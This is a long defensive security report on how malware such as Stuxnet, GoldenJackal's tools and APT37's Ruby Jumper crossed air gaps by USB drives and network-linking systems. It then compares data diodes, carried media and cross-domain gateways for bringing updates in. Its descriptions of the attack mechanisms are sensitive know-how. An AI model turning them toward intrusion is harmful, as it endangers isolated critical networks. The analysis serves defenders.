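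The second account involves an agent recruited by the Dutch intelligence service AIVD. Zetter and Modderkolk (2019), citing intelligence sources in the Yahoo News article *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran*, reported that the CIA and Israel's Mossad asked the AIVD for help in 2004. The agent, an Iranian engineer, then got into Natanz by posing as a mechanic for a front company. According to Dark Reading's summary of the article, *Iranian 'Mole' Carried Stuxnet to Iranian Nuclear Facility*, he either installed the worm from a USB drive or infected the system of another engineer, who unknowingly passed it on while programming the controllers.

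In January 2024 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, in a story Huib Modderkolk worked on, revised the earlier account of who the agent was. It identified him as Erik van Sabben, a Dutchman with business in Iran and an Iranian wife, and reported that he had released the worm in 2007. The newspaper had spoken to dozens of people, including 19 from the Dutch intelligence services, according to Dutch News' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024).

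One of the paper's sources said that van Sabben had installed a water pump with Stuxnet on it. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware* quotes Langner's reply that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". His objection is a good one, since the worm needed a Windows computer. Someone who installs a pump might also bring a laptop or project files, but neither SecurityWeek nor Dutch News mentions any. Michael Hayden, who led the CIA at the time, could not confirm the pump because the information was still classified. The two reports also give different dates for van Sabben's death in a motorcycle accident. SecurityWeek puts it two weeks after the Stuxnet attack, and Dutch News puts it two years after the 2007 mission. Both can be right only if they mean different attacks.

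The Dutch government has neither confirmed nor denied the story. In a written answer to the lower house, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2024), the interior minister, Hugo de Jonge, declined to comment on "alleged" Dutch involvement because the law requires secrecy about the secret services' methods. The *Annual report 2024* (2025) of the CIVD, the parliamentary committee that oversees those services, records that its members met ministers on 18 January 2024 and saw no reason to ask further questions, but what the ministers told them is not public.

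The two accounts can both be true. The 2024 report describes events in 2007, when version 0.5 was in circulation, and the infection logs begin in June 2009. An agent could have brought in the early version by hand, and the attackers could then have turned to contractors for the later ones. Zetter contributed to both accounts. The contractor account has better support for the later versions because anyone with the samples can check the logs, although the logs don't trace the infection into the plant. The agent account is the only detailed one for 2007, but it relies on unnamed sources, and the 2019 and 2024 reports give the agent different nationalities.

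### Controls that would have missed it

A ban on unknown USB sticks would have stopped a stray drive, but not a contractor with a stick or laptop that the plant had approved, or an agent with a pass. A rule that staff use only plant-issued drives would not have been enough either, because a supplier could have emailed an infected Step 7 project that the plant had asked for to an engineer, who then copied it onto a plant-issued stick.

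Suppliers can publish a checksum, a short value computed from a file's contents, so that the recipient can detect any later change. This would not have helped if Stuxnet had infected the project on the supplier's own computer, because the supplier would have computed the checksum from the infected copy and the recipient's copy would have matched it.

Scanners performed poorly for years. The public scanning service received version 0.5 in November 2007, but Symantec recognised it as Stuxnet only after the later versions had become well known. Patching would have closed the old file-sharing flaw, but Microsoft did not fix the shortcut and print flaws until August and September 2010, months after the last known initial infection.

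Controls that did not depend on recognising Stuxnet had a better chance of catching it. The worm put program code into project folders, so a plant that knew what its projects normally contained could have stopped any that arrived with unexpected programs, whoever sent them. Engineers could also have read the controllers' programs back on a computer kept out of the ordinary exchange of files. Stuxnet hid its changes only on computers it had infected, and Symantec noted that an engineer using a clean one could recognise an infected controller.

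## Later malware built to cross air gaps

In a 2021 survey, ESET compared 17 malware frameworks, including Agent.btz and Stuxnet. A framework is a set of malicious programs that work together, usually with some on connected computers and others on isolated ones. Some of the 17 are 15 years apart in age, and four came to light in the first half of 2020.

After debating what should count, ESET's researchers settled on malware that gave attackers a hidden, offline way to communicate with an isolated computer. The communication could run in both directions, or only outwards to carry stolen data.

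All 17 frameworks attacked Windows computers, spied on their targets and crossed the gap by USB drive, mostly with the help of malicious shortcut files or AutoRun. ESET attributes them all to advanced persistent threat groups, which are well-resourced attackers, often working for a state, who pursue chosen targets for months or years.

### What the survey leaves out

The definition partly explains why every framework spied, because it excludes malware that gets in, does damage and communicates with nobody. Stuxnet qualifies because it also collected information. The definition also excludes a sabotaged vendor update that sends nothing back, and an attack through a live link between two networks, because that channel is not offline.

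The USB result is firmer, but it covers only what analysts have seen. Mordechai Guri's team at Ben-Gurion University in Israel has shown many ways to move data off an isolated computer without a drive or cable, for example through the sounds or radio signals the machine gives off. Leaked NSA documents also describe a radio transmitter hidden in USB equipment, code-named Cottonmouth. ESET knew of alleged attacks using such methods, but of none that had been publicly analysed and confirmed. It advises defenders to block what known malware has done before turning to techniques attackers have not been seen using.

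The true number of frameworks is almost certainly higher than 17. Security companies have little visibility into isolated machines, and analysts may find one component on a connected computer without realising that it belongs to a larger set. Discovery can take many years. SecurityWeek gives the example of USBStealer, which nobody described publicly until 2014, although one sample is dated to 2005. ESET knew three of the 17 only from Vault 7, a collection of CIA documents that WikiLeaks published in 2017, and had no samples to examine.

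### The drive as a two-way channel

In most of the frameworks, the attackers operate entirely remotely. They infect a connected computer by ordinary means, such as a malicious email attachment or link, and the malware then infects the USB drives that staff plug in. Once the code runs on an isolated computer, it collects files and hides them on the drive. When the drive returns to the connected computer, the malware there sends the files to the attackers. Agent.btz did a simple version of this with its thumb.dd file.

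About half of the frameworks could only carry data out, so the attackers could not update the malware on the isolated side or change its instructions. Most of the two-way frameworks accepted only a few commands, such as copying files that matched a pattern or running a program stored on the drive.

Commands sent this way travel only as fast as staff carry the drive. If someone takes it across and back once a week, the attackers can send one set of commands and receive one set of results a week. They also need that drive, or another infected one, to return to the connected side.

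ESET groups the ways in which the code first starts on an isolated computer by what the user has to do:

- The user does nothing, because the malware exploits a flaw in Windows. The shortcut flaw that Stuxnet used is the best-known example.
- The user opens something that looks harmless, such as an infected document or software installer.
- Someone with physical access runs the malware on purpose.

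Offline frameworks, as ESET calls them, are rarer. They have no internet-connected part, so they need a person on site to prepare the drive, run the malware and collect the results. The Hacker News (2021) lists Brutal Kangaroo, EZCheese and ProjectSauron as examples.

Ramsay, which ESET described in 2020, shows how an installer can become infected, which is the greatest concern for anyone who carries updates. According to the account that Schneier reproduces in *Ramsay Malware*, some versions attached a copy of the malware to every program file they found on removable drives and shared network folders. A genuine installer could therefore leave the vendor clean and become infected on the drive. Because Ramsay, unlike Agent.btz, altered the file, staff who checked it against the vendor's published hash on the isolated side would have seen the change.

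Trend Micro tracked the group Tropic Trooper, which had used malware named USBferry since 2014 to look for documents about defence and shipping. The group knew that military bodies might make staff check USB drives on a quarantined machine before using them, so it looked for related organisations with weaker protection. In one case it moved from a military hospital to the military's physically isolated network.

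### GoldenJackal

GoldenJackal is an espionage group that has attacked governments and diplomats in Europe, the Middle East and South Asia since at least 2019. In October 2024 ESET published an analysis of two sets of the group's tools. The group used the first set at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus from August 2019. The survey of 17 frameworks came out more than two years later but did not include this set, because ESET recognised the attack only after it found the second set in 2022.

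ESET reconstructs the embassy attack as a series of trips by a USB drive:

1. **Inwards.** Malware on an internet-connected computer copies itself to the drive, along with a program that ESET named GoldenDealer. On the isolated computer, the user opens what looks like a folder and starts the malware.
2. **Outwards.** GoldenDealer writes a description of the isolated computer onto the drive, including its users, running processes and installed programs. Back on the connected computer, GoldenDealer sends this to the attackers' server, which replies with one or more further programs.
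3. **Inwards.** GoldenDealer on the isolated computer copies those programs from the drive and runs them. The user does not have to open anything this time.
4. **Outwards.** The drive carries stolen files back to the connected computer, where another program, GoldenRobo, sends them to the attackers.

The attackers could choose programs to suit the software already installed, and with one round trip a week, those programs would start running a week after the first infection. GoldenRobo took office documents changed within the previous seven days. It also took certificates, encryption keys and settings for private network connections, all of which could help with another intrusion.

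The first step relied on tricking the user into running the malware. ESET believes that the malware hid a real folder on the drive and gave itself that folder's name and a folder icon, as a later GoldenJackal worm did. Patching Windows or switching off AutoRun does not stop this, because the user starts the program. Allowing only approved programs to run would have blocked it.

ESET never found out how the attackers first got into the embassy, and it inferred the spreading component from the later worm. It also assumed that some program copied files from the isolated computer to the drive, but did not find one. GoldenDealer's developers almost certainly meant it to cross an air gap, since it checks for an internet connection and behaves differently on machines without one. The evidence that documents from the embassy's isolated computers reached the attackers is more circumstantial.

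From May 2022 to March 2024 GoldenJackal repeatedly attacked a government organisation in a European Union country, splitting the work among several computers. Some collected files, including those on any USB drive that staff plugged in, while others passed files and settings around the local network or sent stolen material out. They sent it through Google Drive and Microsoft's Outlook mail servers, which an administrator would expect to see in ordinary traffic. One tool discarded emails from a long list of senders, many of them newsletters and press offices. ESET took the list as a sign that the attackers had been reading the organisation's mail for some time.

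It is less clear whether this second attack crossed an air gap. One of the tools, GoldenAce, spread malware and retrieved files by USB drive, but ESET notes that its makers had not built it specifically for isolated systems. How the attackers first got in is again unknown. Kaspersky had earlier reported that GoldenJackal used malicious documents and software with malware hidden inside, so they may have used an infected installer. ESET did not attribute the group to any country, though a term in one tool is a possible sign that its developers speak Russian.

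### Ruby Jumper

In December 2025, researchers at the US security company Zscaler discovered a campaign they named Ruby Jumper. They attribute it with high confidence to APT37, a hacking group backed by North Korea. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes how the campaign worked.

The attack begins when a victim opens a malicious shortcut file on a connected computer. The shortcut displays a decoy document, an Arabic translation of a North Korean newspaper article about the Palestinian-Israeli conflict, while it installs malware in the background. One of the malicious programs installs a complete copy of the Ruby programming language and disguises it as a USB utility, so much of what an administrator would find on the disk is genuine software. Windows then runs the disguised copy every five minutes.

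Two programs handle USB drives. One of them, VIRUSTASK, spreads the infection by hiding the files already on a drive and putting shortcuts with the same names in their place. A user on another computer who opens what looks like a familiar document starts the malware. Unlike Stuxnet's shortcuts, these do not depend on a flaw in Windows.

On a connected computer, THUMBSBD puts the attackers' orders on the drive, in a hidden folder that resembles the Windows recycle bin. On the isolated computer, it reads the orders, carries out those addressed to that machine and writes the results back to the drive. It can list and copy files, run commands and change its own settings. Most of the two-way frameworks in ESET's survey could do less.

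The campaign also installed two surveillance programs, one of which could record keystrokes, sound and video. Both communicated with the attackers over the internet, one directly and the other through commercial cloud storage, so on an isolated machine the attackers would have had to depend on THUMBSBD.

Park does not identify any isolated network that the campaign reached. The decoy suggested a target interested in North Korean views, who may not have had an air-gapped computer. A file that VIRUSTASK needs to infect the next machine was also empty when the malware first installed it, and Park thinks the attackers filled it in later, by hand or by command. The report is good evidence of what APT37 has built, but weaker evidence that the group has used it successfully across an air gap.

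### South Korea's linked networks

Many South Korean organisations keep their internal network separate from the one their staff use for the internet. Some connect the two with a network-linking system, which passes approved data from one side to the other. Networks linked this way are not air-gapped under the strict definition, but the linking system does the same job as a person carrying files on a USB drive. In three South Korean cases, attackers crossed between the networks at the point where they met.

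In the first, attackers broke into the South Korean military in August 2016. They had started the year before with the company that supplied its antivirus software, according to Proto Thema's *North Korean hackers stole US* (2017), a reprint of a New York Times report. Choi's *Government Loses Lawsuit Against Domestic Companies* reports that military prosecutors concluded the attackers had studied the supplier's certificates and source code, then entered the ministry's antivirus relay server, which passed the supplier's files on to the ministry's computers. The attackers used that server to infect military computers connected to the internet.

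The malware reached the internal network through a second failure. Investigators said that someone had mistakenly connected that network to the internet during maintenance. The government later blamed the way contractors had built the system. It sued the network contractor and the antivirus supplier for 5 billion won, alleging that they had joined the two networks' servers instead of separating them and had failed to report the hack after the police told them about it. The government lost the case in 2020. Choi does not report the court's reasons, so the ruling does not show which explanation is right. Under either one, there was no air gap when the malware crossed.

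The attack infected 3,200 computers, 700 of them on the internal network. When it first became public that autumn, a member of parliament's defence committee thought the attackers had probably taken nothing sensitive from the internal network because it was kept separate, according to Security Affairs' *South Korea's military cyber command was hacked last month*. By December the defence ministry had acknowledged that the attackers had stolen military documents. Stars and Stripes (2016) reports that the military did not disconnect the affected server until October, two months after the malware arrived.

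In October 2017 another lawmaker, Rhee Cheol-hee, put the loss at 235 gigabytes, including joint US and South Korean war plans. The military had still not identified nearly 80 per cent of the data. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of South Korean government computers (2016)* describes this as confirmation by South Korean officials, but the ministry's spokesman declined to comment on Rhee's figures. As evidence against North Korea, investigators cited internet addresses in Shenyang, a Chinese city they had previously linked to North Korean hackers, and similarities with earlier malware. North Korea denied involvement.

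Kim and Park, one of whom worked at Army headquarters, responded in *A Study on the hacking countermeasures in Military security* (2017) by urging the military to give up its "blind faith" in the internal network and to tighten control where that network meets the internet.

The second case involved a defence company. The Korean National Police Agency's press release *경찰청･방위사업청 등 관계기관 합동 특별점검을 통해 북한의 케이(K)-방산업체 해킹 공격 규명* (April 2024) describes it. From November 2022 Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, infected a server on the company's external network. The attackers took control of the internal network through a port left open for testing on the network-linking system. They collected material from the development team's computers and sent it to a cloud server abroad. Investigators confirmed that data had left six internal computers. Some of the firms examined in the same inquiry did not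 know they had been hacked until the police contacted them.

*DPRK state-linked cyber actors conduct software supply chain attacks* (2023), by the South Korean and British cyber security authorities NIS and NCSC, describes the third attack, which took place in March 2023. The attackers planted malicious code in an article on a news website, and the code ran only for visitors from certain internet addresses. It exploited a flaw in MagicLine4NX, a security authentication program, and gave the attackers control of a computer on the victim's external network. They then used a previously unknown flaw in the network-linking system to get into its internet-side server. The system regularly copied data to a matching server on the internal side, and this normal copying delivered the malware.

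Data left the defence company, but in the 2023 attack, control of outgoing data kept the attackers from getting any out, even though the incoming checks had failed completely. Their malware tried to send a first message through the linking system to a server on the internet, and the system's security policy blocked it. The two agencies thought that the attackers could otherwise have taken large amounts of information.

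### USB habits and the update channel

| Case | How the attackers crossed | Whether data left the isolated side |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean military, 2016 | Antivirus relay server, then a link between the networks | Yes, 235 gigabytes according to a lawmaker |
| South Asian embassy, 2019 | USB drive | Probably, but ESET did not find the program that copied the files |
| South Korean defence company, from 2022 | Port left open on a network-linking system | Yes, from six computers |
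| European government body, 2022–2024 | USB drives, though not clearly across an air gap | Not established |
| Organisation in the 2023 advisory | Flaw in a network-linking system | No, the system blocked the first message |
| Ruby Jumper, 2025 | USB drive | No isolated victim identified |

Most known crossings depended on staff who carried USB drives between computers as part of their work. Alexis Dorais-Joncas, an ESET researcher, describes attackers exploiting outdated systems and "poor employee habits". "Poor" is a little unfair to staff who had no other way to move their files. At the embassy, opening a folder with a familiar name on a familiar drive would have been enough.

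Only the 2016 case involved a system that delivers software updates, and there the antivirus server spread the malware only among the internet-connected computers. In none of these cases are attackers known to have crossed an air gap inside an update that the vendor itself had signed and published.

This is probably because breaking into a vendor takes more work than infecting a drive, and because most malware spread through vendors is still designed for computers with internet access. The UK and South Korean agencies also describe the 2023 attack on 3CX, whose phone software went out to customers with malicious code inside a signed installer. The code waited at least a week, then went online to find its next stage. On an isolated Windows computer, the installer would have passed a signature check, but the code could not have reached its next stage.

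Known cases may also be rare partly because of how analysts search. ESET's definition excludes malware that sends nothing back, and security companies would have nothing to detect if an update ran quietly on an isolated network. The South Korean losses are better documented than the USB ones, probably because investigators could examine servers on both sides of the link, whereas a USB stick usually keeps no record of where it has been.

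The defences differ too. Approved-program lists and checks on every file on a drive would have hindered GoldenJackal and Ruby Jumper, but they would have done little about an open test port, which somebody had to notice and close. Network-linking systems also have software flaws of their own, so an organisation that uses one to bring in patches has to patch that system as well. The 2023 attackers used a flaw that had no patch yet.

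## Choosing between carried media, data diodes and cross-domain gateways

Operators can carry an update across an air gap on removable media, send it through a data diode, which is a one-way hardware link, or use a cross-domain gateway, which inspects the update and releases it according to set rules. Many sites combine these methods. For example, a plant may send measurements out through a diode and bring patches in on discs.

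### Carried media

Staff on the connected side copy the update to a disc or drive, check it at a scanning station, carry it across and load it on the isolated side. Logiq, a British security supplier, says a small isolated site may rely on this method, while a larger programme may use an automated gateway or a one-way link.

The main choice is whether computers on the isolated side can write to the media. After the recording software closes a write-once disc, no drive can add files to it, so malware on the isolated side cannot copy stolen documents onto it. GoldenJackal's attack on the embassy would have stalled after the first trip, because the malware could not have used the disc to send out its description of the isolated computer. A disc gives less protection on the way in, since an infected computer on the connected side can add a malicious file during recording.

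Australia's signals intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, strongly encourages write-once media for transfers between security domains in its *Guidelines for media* (2026). The 2025 edition allows an exception if the receiving system can guarantee read-only access. One way to do this is with a write blocker, a device that sits between a USB drive and the computer and stops every write command.

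Staff have to sanitise rewritable media after each transfer, erasing it so that nobody can recover the data. They also have to sanitise new media before first use, because it may already contain malicious code. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that sanitising does not lower the classification of flash memory from secret and top secret systems, so staff cannot take a USB stick that has stored secret data back to the connected side for next month's patches.

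Unlike an optical disc, which has no electronics, a USB stick contains a controller chip with its own firmware. An attacker could alter that firmware, for example to make the stick behave like a keyboard, and erasing the stored files would not undo the change.

Optical discs are slow for large transfers. A single-layer Blu-ray disc holds 25 GB, so 200 GB of updates fills eight. At 27 MB per second, writing them one after another takes about two hours, and reading them takes another two. An external drive that runs at 200 MB per second takes about 17 minutes to fill and another 17 to empty. With a drive of that speed, most of the delay comes from waiting for an authorised person to make the trip.

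The person making the transfer is also the main control. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026) make users accountable for every transfer they perform.

### How a data diode works

A fibre-optic link usually has two strands of glass, one for each direction, each with a laser at the sending end and a detector at the receiving end. A data diode keeps only one strand, so the sending side has only a laser, the receiving side has only a detector, and there is no light path back.

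According to the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, an industry group concerned with plant security, a simple home-built diode must guarantee that no fibre runs from the receiving side's transmit port to the sending side's receive port, and that the sender's transmitter cannot receive. An inspector can confirm both by examining the hardware, without trusting any software. Operators can also buy ready-made diodes, some of them certified at the highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing security products. Isode, a software company, notes that some makers enforce the direction with electronic circuits in a chip instead of with light.

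The advantage of a diode over a firewall is that nobody can reverse it by changing a setting. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, issued in January 2026 by the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and seven partner agencies from six other countries, notes that a configuration mistake cannot restore two-way traffic through a diode. The guidance covers the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines.

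### Sending files without a reply

Most programs that move files need replies from the receiving computer, which a data diode blocks. Web browsers and update tools generally use the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), in which two computers exchange messages to set up a connection before they send any data. The sender then waits for acknowledgements, resends whatever the receiver has not confirmed, and slows down if the receiver falls behind. Over a diode, the first message gets no reply, so the connection fails before any of the file is sent. Encrypted web connections fail as well, because both computers must take part in agreeing on a key.

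Operators solve this with a proxy server at each end:

1. The sending proxy accepts the file over an ordinary two-way connection on its own side.
2. It cuts the file into numbered packets and sends them through the diode. It commonly uses the User Datagram Protocol (UDP), according to Isode, which lets a computer send packets without expecting a reply.
3. The receiving proxy puts the packets in order, checks the result and delivers the file over a new connection on the other side.

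Update tools still cannot work across an inward diode by themselves, because they normally ask a server which versions exist and then request the ones they need, and no request can travel back out through the diode. Staff on the connected side have to push complete sets of files, and the isolated computers then update from a local copy. Unless someone carries out a list of the products the isolated side runs, staff also have to send more than it needs.

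The sender also receives no notice when a packet is lost. If an operator sends 200 GB through a diode rated at 1 gigabit per second and achieves 80 per cent of that speed, with the rest going to packet headers, pauses and a safety margin, the transfer takes about 33 minutes (1.6 trillion bits at 0.8 billion bits a second is 2,000 seconds).

A 200 GB transfer needs about 143 million packets if each carries 1,400 bytes. At a loss rate of one in a million, about 143 packets never arrive, and the chance that every packet arrives is effectively zero. The lost packets contain only about 200 kB, but an installer with a piece missing is usually useless.

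The simplest remedy for lost packets is to send everything twice. A packet is then missing only if both copies are lost, which happens to one packet in a trillion if the losses are independent. At that rate, about one in 7,000 transfers of 143 million packets would be incomplete, but each transfer takes twice as long.

Error-correcting codes do the same job with much less extra data. In the simplest kind, the sending proxy combines 100 packets, bit by bit, into a 101st. If one packet goes missing, the receiving proxy can reconstruct it from the other 100. Stronger codes add more repair packets and can recover as many missing packets as they add.

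| Method | Sending time for 200 GB | Chance that data is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Send once | 33 minutes | Almost certain |
| One repair packet per 100 | 34 minutes | About 1 in 140 |
| Two repair packets per 100 | 34 minutes | About 1 in 4 million |
| Send everything twice | 67 minutes | About 1 in 7,000 |

These figures assume that packet losses are independent, but losses often come in bursts. The fibre itself causes few of them, since the standard for gigabit fibre links allows about one wrong bit in a trillion, which would damage one or two packets in this transfer. Heavier losses usually happen because the receiving proxy cannot store data quickly enough and drops a long run of packets. If it drops 150 in a row, it may lose an entire group of 100 along with the repair packets. Sending each packet twice in quick succession fails for the same reason. Operators can reduce the risk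 by sending more slowly than the receiver's top speed, spreading each group over a longer stretch of the transfer, and repeating the whole file later.

The receiving proxy also has to confirm that it has rebuilt the file correctly, so the sending proxy sends a cryptographic hash of the file with the data. If the receiving proxy computes a different hash, it discards the file and waits for the next scheduled repeat, or someone telephones the other side to ask for one. The hash catches only accidental damage, because an attacker who controlled the sending proxy could change the file and send a matching hash. The isolated side therefore also needs a signature that the sending proxy could not have made.

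### Which way the diode points

Secret networks usually point a diode inward, so that data can enter but not leave. *Diodes* (2025), from the security manual of New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau, explains that one-way flow makes it much harder for an attacker to use the same path both to break in and to take information out. In a typical inward transfer, an agency takes publicly available data into a secret analysis system (Australian Signals Directorate, 2022).

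If an inward data diode had been the only way across the air gap, the operators of GoldenJackal and Ruby Jumper could have sent malware in but received nothing back. Stuxnet needed no reply, so it would have been unaffected.

Industrial plants usually point the diode outward, because their operators tend to worry more about someone sending commands to the equipment than about someone seeing its readings. In the January 2026 principles, the NCSC and its partners recommend outbound-only connections wherever possible, and suggest that high-risk sites consider enforcing this with hardware. They describe a plant that copies the database of its measurements (the historian) over a one-way link to a buffer zone. Office staff query the copy and never connect to the plant. If the plant must cut its other connections during an attack, it may be able to leave the diode running so that people outside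 can still see what the equipment is doing.

An outward diode cannot bring updates in, so the plant needs another way to get them. It can carry them in on media, which leaves it exposed to contractors' infected devices, the route Langner described at Natanz. Or it can let a vendor connect through an intermediary server in the buffer zone, which staff switch on only when they need it. This is a live connection, so a plant that uses it no longer has an air gap. Once malware is inside, it can hide stolen data among the readings that leave through the diode.

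An inward diode is also useful at some plants. The agencies suggest one for sending logs and network traffic recordings, which are hard to inspect, into an isolated monitoring system.

### What a diode does not check

A diode "solely ensures data directionality", according to the agencies, and does not inspect content. The signed but malicious 3CX installer would have passed through an inward diode intact.

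If operators try to fix this by putting a checking program on the isolated side of the diode, the program has to read each file's structure, and a flaw in it could let a malicious file take over a computer already on the protected side. The NCSC and its partners therefore do not regard a diode followed by checking software as a cross-domain solution. At a minimum, they expect hardware to verify the structure of untrusted content first.

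They also warn against installing one diode in each direction when software on the trusted side processes the untrusted content and coordinates the two flows, because the two diodes then amount to an ordinary two-way connection.

New Zealand appears to require something similar. Under the GCSB's *Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (2025), a two-way gateway between a secret network and a less classified one must have a separate path for each direction, each with its own diode and physically separate equipment. The GCSB adds that such gateways generally carry only highly structured formal messages. A filter can check such messages field by field, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Neither agency considers two diodes enough without strict checks on what passes through them.

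Software is much harder to check this way, because a program can have a valid structure and still do harm when it runs. Verifying the structure in hardware protects the inspecting computer but gives little assurance that the update is safe.

Official rules mostly concern how thoroughly evaluators must have tested the diode. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026) requires evaluated diodes on one-way gateways between networks, and a more demanding "high assurance" evaluation if either network is secret or top secret. New Zealand's GCSB requires high assurance for confidential networks and above, and accepts a more basic evaluation for restricted ones. It also advises agencies to monitor how much data crosses, because a sudden change may be a sign of an attack.

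New Zealand's rules also treat the two directions differently. Agencies may not build a gateway that lets data flow directly from a secret network to an unclassified one, but the list of required diodes covers one-way links between the two. Agencies could therefore feed public software directly into a secret network through a diode that has passed a high assurance evaluation.

### Cross-domain gateways

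A cross-domain gateway, which government texts usually call a cross-domain solution, controls which way data can move and checks its content. The Australian Signals Directorate lists diodes, protocol adaptors and content filters among its typical parts. An adaptor ends the incoming connection, takes out the data and starts a new connection on the other side, so an attacker cannot send malformed network traffic straight through.

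Under the rules in the Australian Signals Directorate's manual, a file on its way into a classified network goes through roughly these steps:

1. The gateway accepts only file types on an approved list. It unpacks archives and decrypts encrypted files so that the filters can see the contents.
2. Filters check that the file matches its format, scan it for malware and validate any digital signature or checksum.
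3. The gateway blocks files that are malicious or that it cannot inspect. It holds suspicious ones until someone reviews them.
4. The file crosses on a path that is separate from the outgoing one, and the gateway logs the transfer.

Some of the manual's other rules suit documents better than software. They call for gateways to convert files to another format, such as Word documents to PDF, and to remove active content such as macros. Doing either to an installer would break its signature and probably the installer as well. The Directorate accepts that some file types do not benefit from conversion. Gateways also cannot inspect encrypted firmware that only the target device can decrypt. An operator importing updates through a gateway therefore needs separate rules for software, under which the gateway accepts named packages from named vendors, verifies their signatures and passes them on unchanged.

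A gateway can work in both directions, which lets the isolated side request updates and confirm that they have arrived, but also gives malware a possible way to send data out. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data inside valid data. A gateway that handles complex files can reduce leaks but is unlikely to stop them entirely. Rules on outgoing traffic can still make a large difference, as they did in the 2023 South Korean attack.

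Gateways also need regular attention from specialists. Australian organisations must test theirs, including one-way gateways built around a diode, after every configuration change and at least every six months, and have them independently assessed at least every two years. For secret and top secret networks, they must consult the Directorate and follow its directions. The GCSB's *Data Import and Export* (2025) requires New Zealand agencies to filter imports to classified networks with a product designed for the purpose and to audit the logs at least monthly.

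An office inside the NSA maintains the United States' baseline list of products. ExecutiveBiz's *Everfox MESA Added to NCDSMO Baseline List* reported one addition in March 2026, after the product completed laboratory testing.

### From one appliance to a pipeline

In May 2026 the NCSC changed its advice on how to design these crossings. *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) presents cross domain as an approach to managing the risks in an organisation's data flows, "not just a single appliance which sits between two networks". Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* describes this approach as a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves between zones of trust.

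The earlier approach concentrated on the gateway. UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security* described 13 principles, each addressing a particular type of attack, and assessors were to measure a gateway against all of them. According to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, six new design principles replace these. The NCSC no longer recommends the old ones for new end-to-end designs, though they will stay in its assurance scheme for the medium term. It is also retiring its older pattern for importing data and has promised templates for the new approach.

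For a software update, a machine on the connected side might fetch the files and verify their signatures. A diode or a closed disc would then carry them across, and other machines would check their hashes, test the software and release it. Under this approach, the operator first decides which checks the data needs and where to run them, then chooses a crossing that fits.

The NCSC wrote the guidance for organisations that expect targeted attacks by people who can find or buy exploits for unknown flaws and use several in succession. The attackers in the 2023 South Korean case did this, and an organisation that relied on the linking system alone to stop incoming malware would have had no other defence against them.

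The drawback is that operators must design more for themselves, because they can no longer buy an approved product and assume that it covers every transfer. That assumption was never quite safe, since the Australian Cyber Security Centre had warned that a risk assessment for one gateway does not automatically apply to another. But a small plant without specialist staff will find an architecture harder to follow than a product list, at least until the templates appear. The NCSC wants to reach such organisations. techUK's *Cross domain* (2026), a trade association notice, advertised an NCSC briefing on 1 October 2026 about using defence and intelligence techniques more widely in industry.

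### Comparing the three

| | Carried media | Inward data diode | Cross-domain gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Cheap equipment, but staff time for every transfer | The diode, two proxies and their upkeep | Usually the highest, with several tested parts and rules to maintain |
| Speed for 200 GB | About 35 minutes of copying with a fast disk or four hours with discs, plus the wait for a courier | About 35 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, at any hour | Transfer time plus inspection, and a wait if someone has to review a file |
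| Audit trail | A register that staff fill in | Automatic logs at both proxies | Automatic logs of files, checks and decisions |
| Human error | An infected drive or a skipped scan | The wrong files, but never the wrong direction | A bad rule or an open port |
| Exposure to theft | High if drives come back, low if closed discs stay inside | None through the link itself | Depends on the outgoing rules |

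Diodes and gateways produce better records than people do, but the sending proxy of an inward diode can log only what it sent, because nothing comes back to confirm what arrived. The operator can send that log through the diode with the files and have staff on the isolated side compare it with the record of what arrived.

For most sites, the choice depends on how often they import something. A plant that installs patches once a quarter gains little speed from a diode, and closed discs give it good protection against theft at low cost. A network that needs new malware signatures every day has a stronger case for a diode. Moving from a weekly courier to a daily transfer cuts the average wait to cross from three and a half days to 12 hours, although the benefit is smaller if testing then takes a week. A two-way gateway makes sense when the isolated side must regularly exchange information with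 other networks, but updates alone rarely justify one.

A diode or gateway also protects only the traffic that goes through it. The 2016 attack on South Korea's military came through a connection that should not have existed. An operator who installs a diode but still lets staff plug in USB drives leaves open the route that most known air-gap malware has used.

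## Collecting and authenticating updates on the connected side

Before an update crosses the air gap, staff have to verify that it came from the vendor and that nobody has changed it since. They do this on a staging host, a machine that holds incoming software for checks. The staging host needs internet access to fetch updates, so attackers can reach it too.

Sites differ in the details, but a careful procedure runs roughly as follows:

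1. An administrator on the isolated side requests a named product and version. If no data may leave, the request goes by telephone or on paper.
2. A staff member downloads the files to the staging host from the vendor's own site or repository.
3. The staff member verifies the vendor's signature with a public key that the site already holds.
4. The staging host computes a cryptographic hash of every file and writes a manifest, a list of the files with their hashes, versions and sources.
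5. A second person compares the manifest with the request, repeats the signature and hash checks on another machine, and signs the manifest.
6. Staff seal the files and the signed manifest into one bundle, such as a closed disc, and pass it on for scanning.

The second person needs a separate machine and a signing key that the staging host never holds, so that an attacker who controls the host cannot approve altered files. According to Sonatype, some rules already require two people for transfers into classified networks. Everfox's *Importing Updates into an Air-Gapped Network* describes a commercial tool that automates much of this sequence for Windows updates. The tool writes a manifest for each update and checks signatures again on the isolated side, but it runs on a schedule without a human approver.

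Unlike the vendor's signatures, the manifest also lets the isolated side reject any file that is not on the list, including the kind of extra file that Agent.btz left on drives, and see if an expected file is missing.

### Building an offline mirror

Copying individual installers works for a few machines, but larger sites usually keep an offline mirror, a complete local copy of a software repository. Staff refresh the mirror with each transfer, and the isolated computers update from it with their normal tools.

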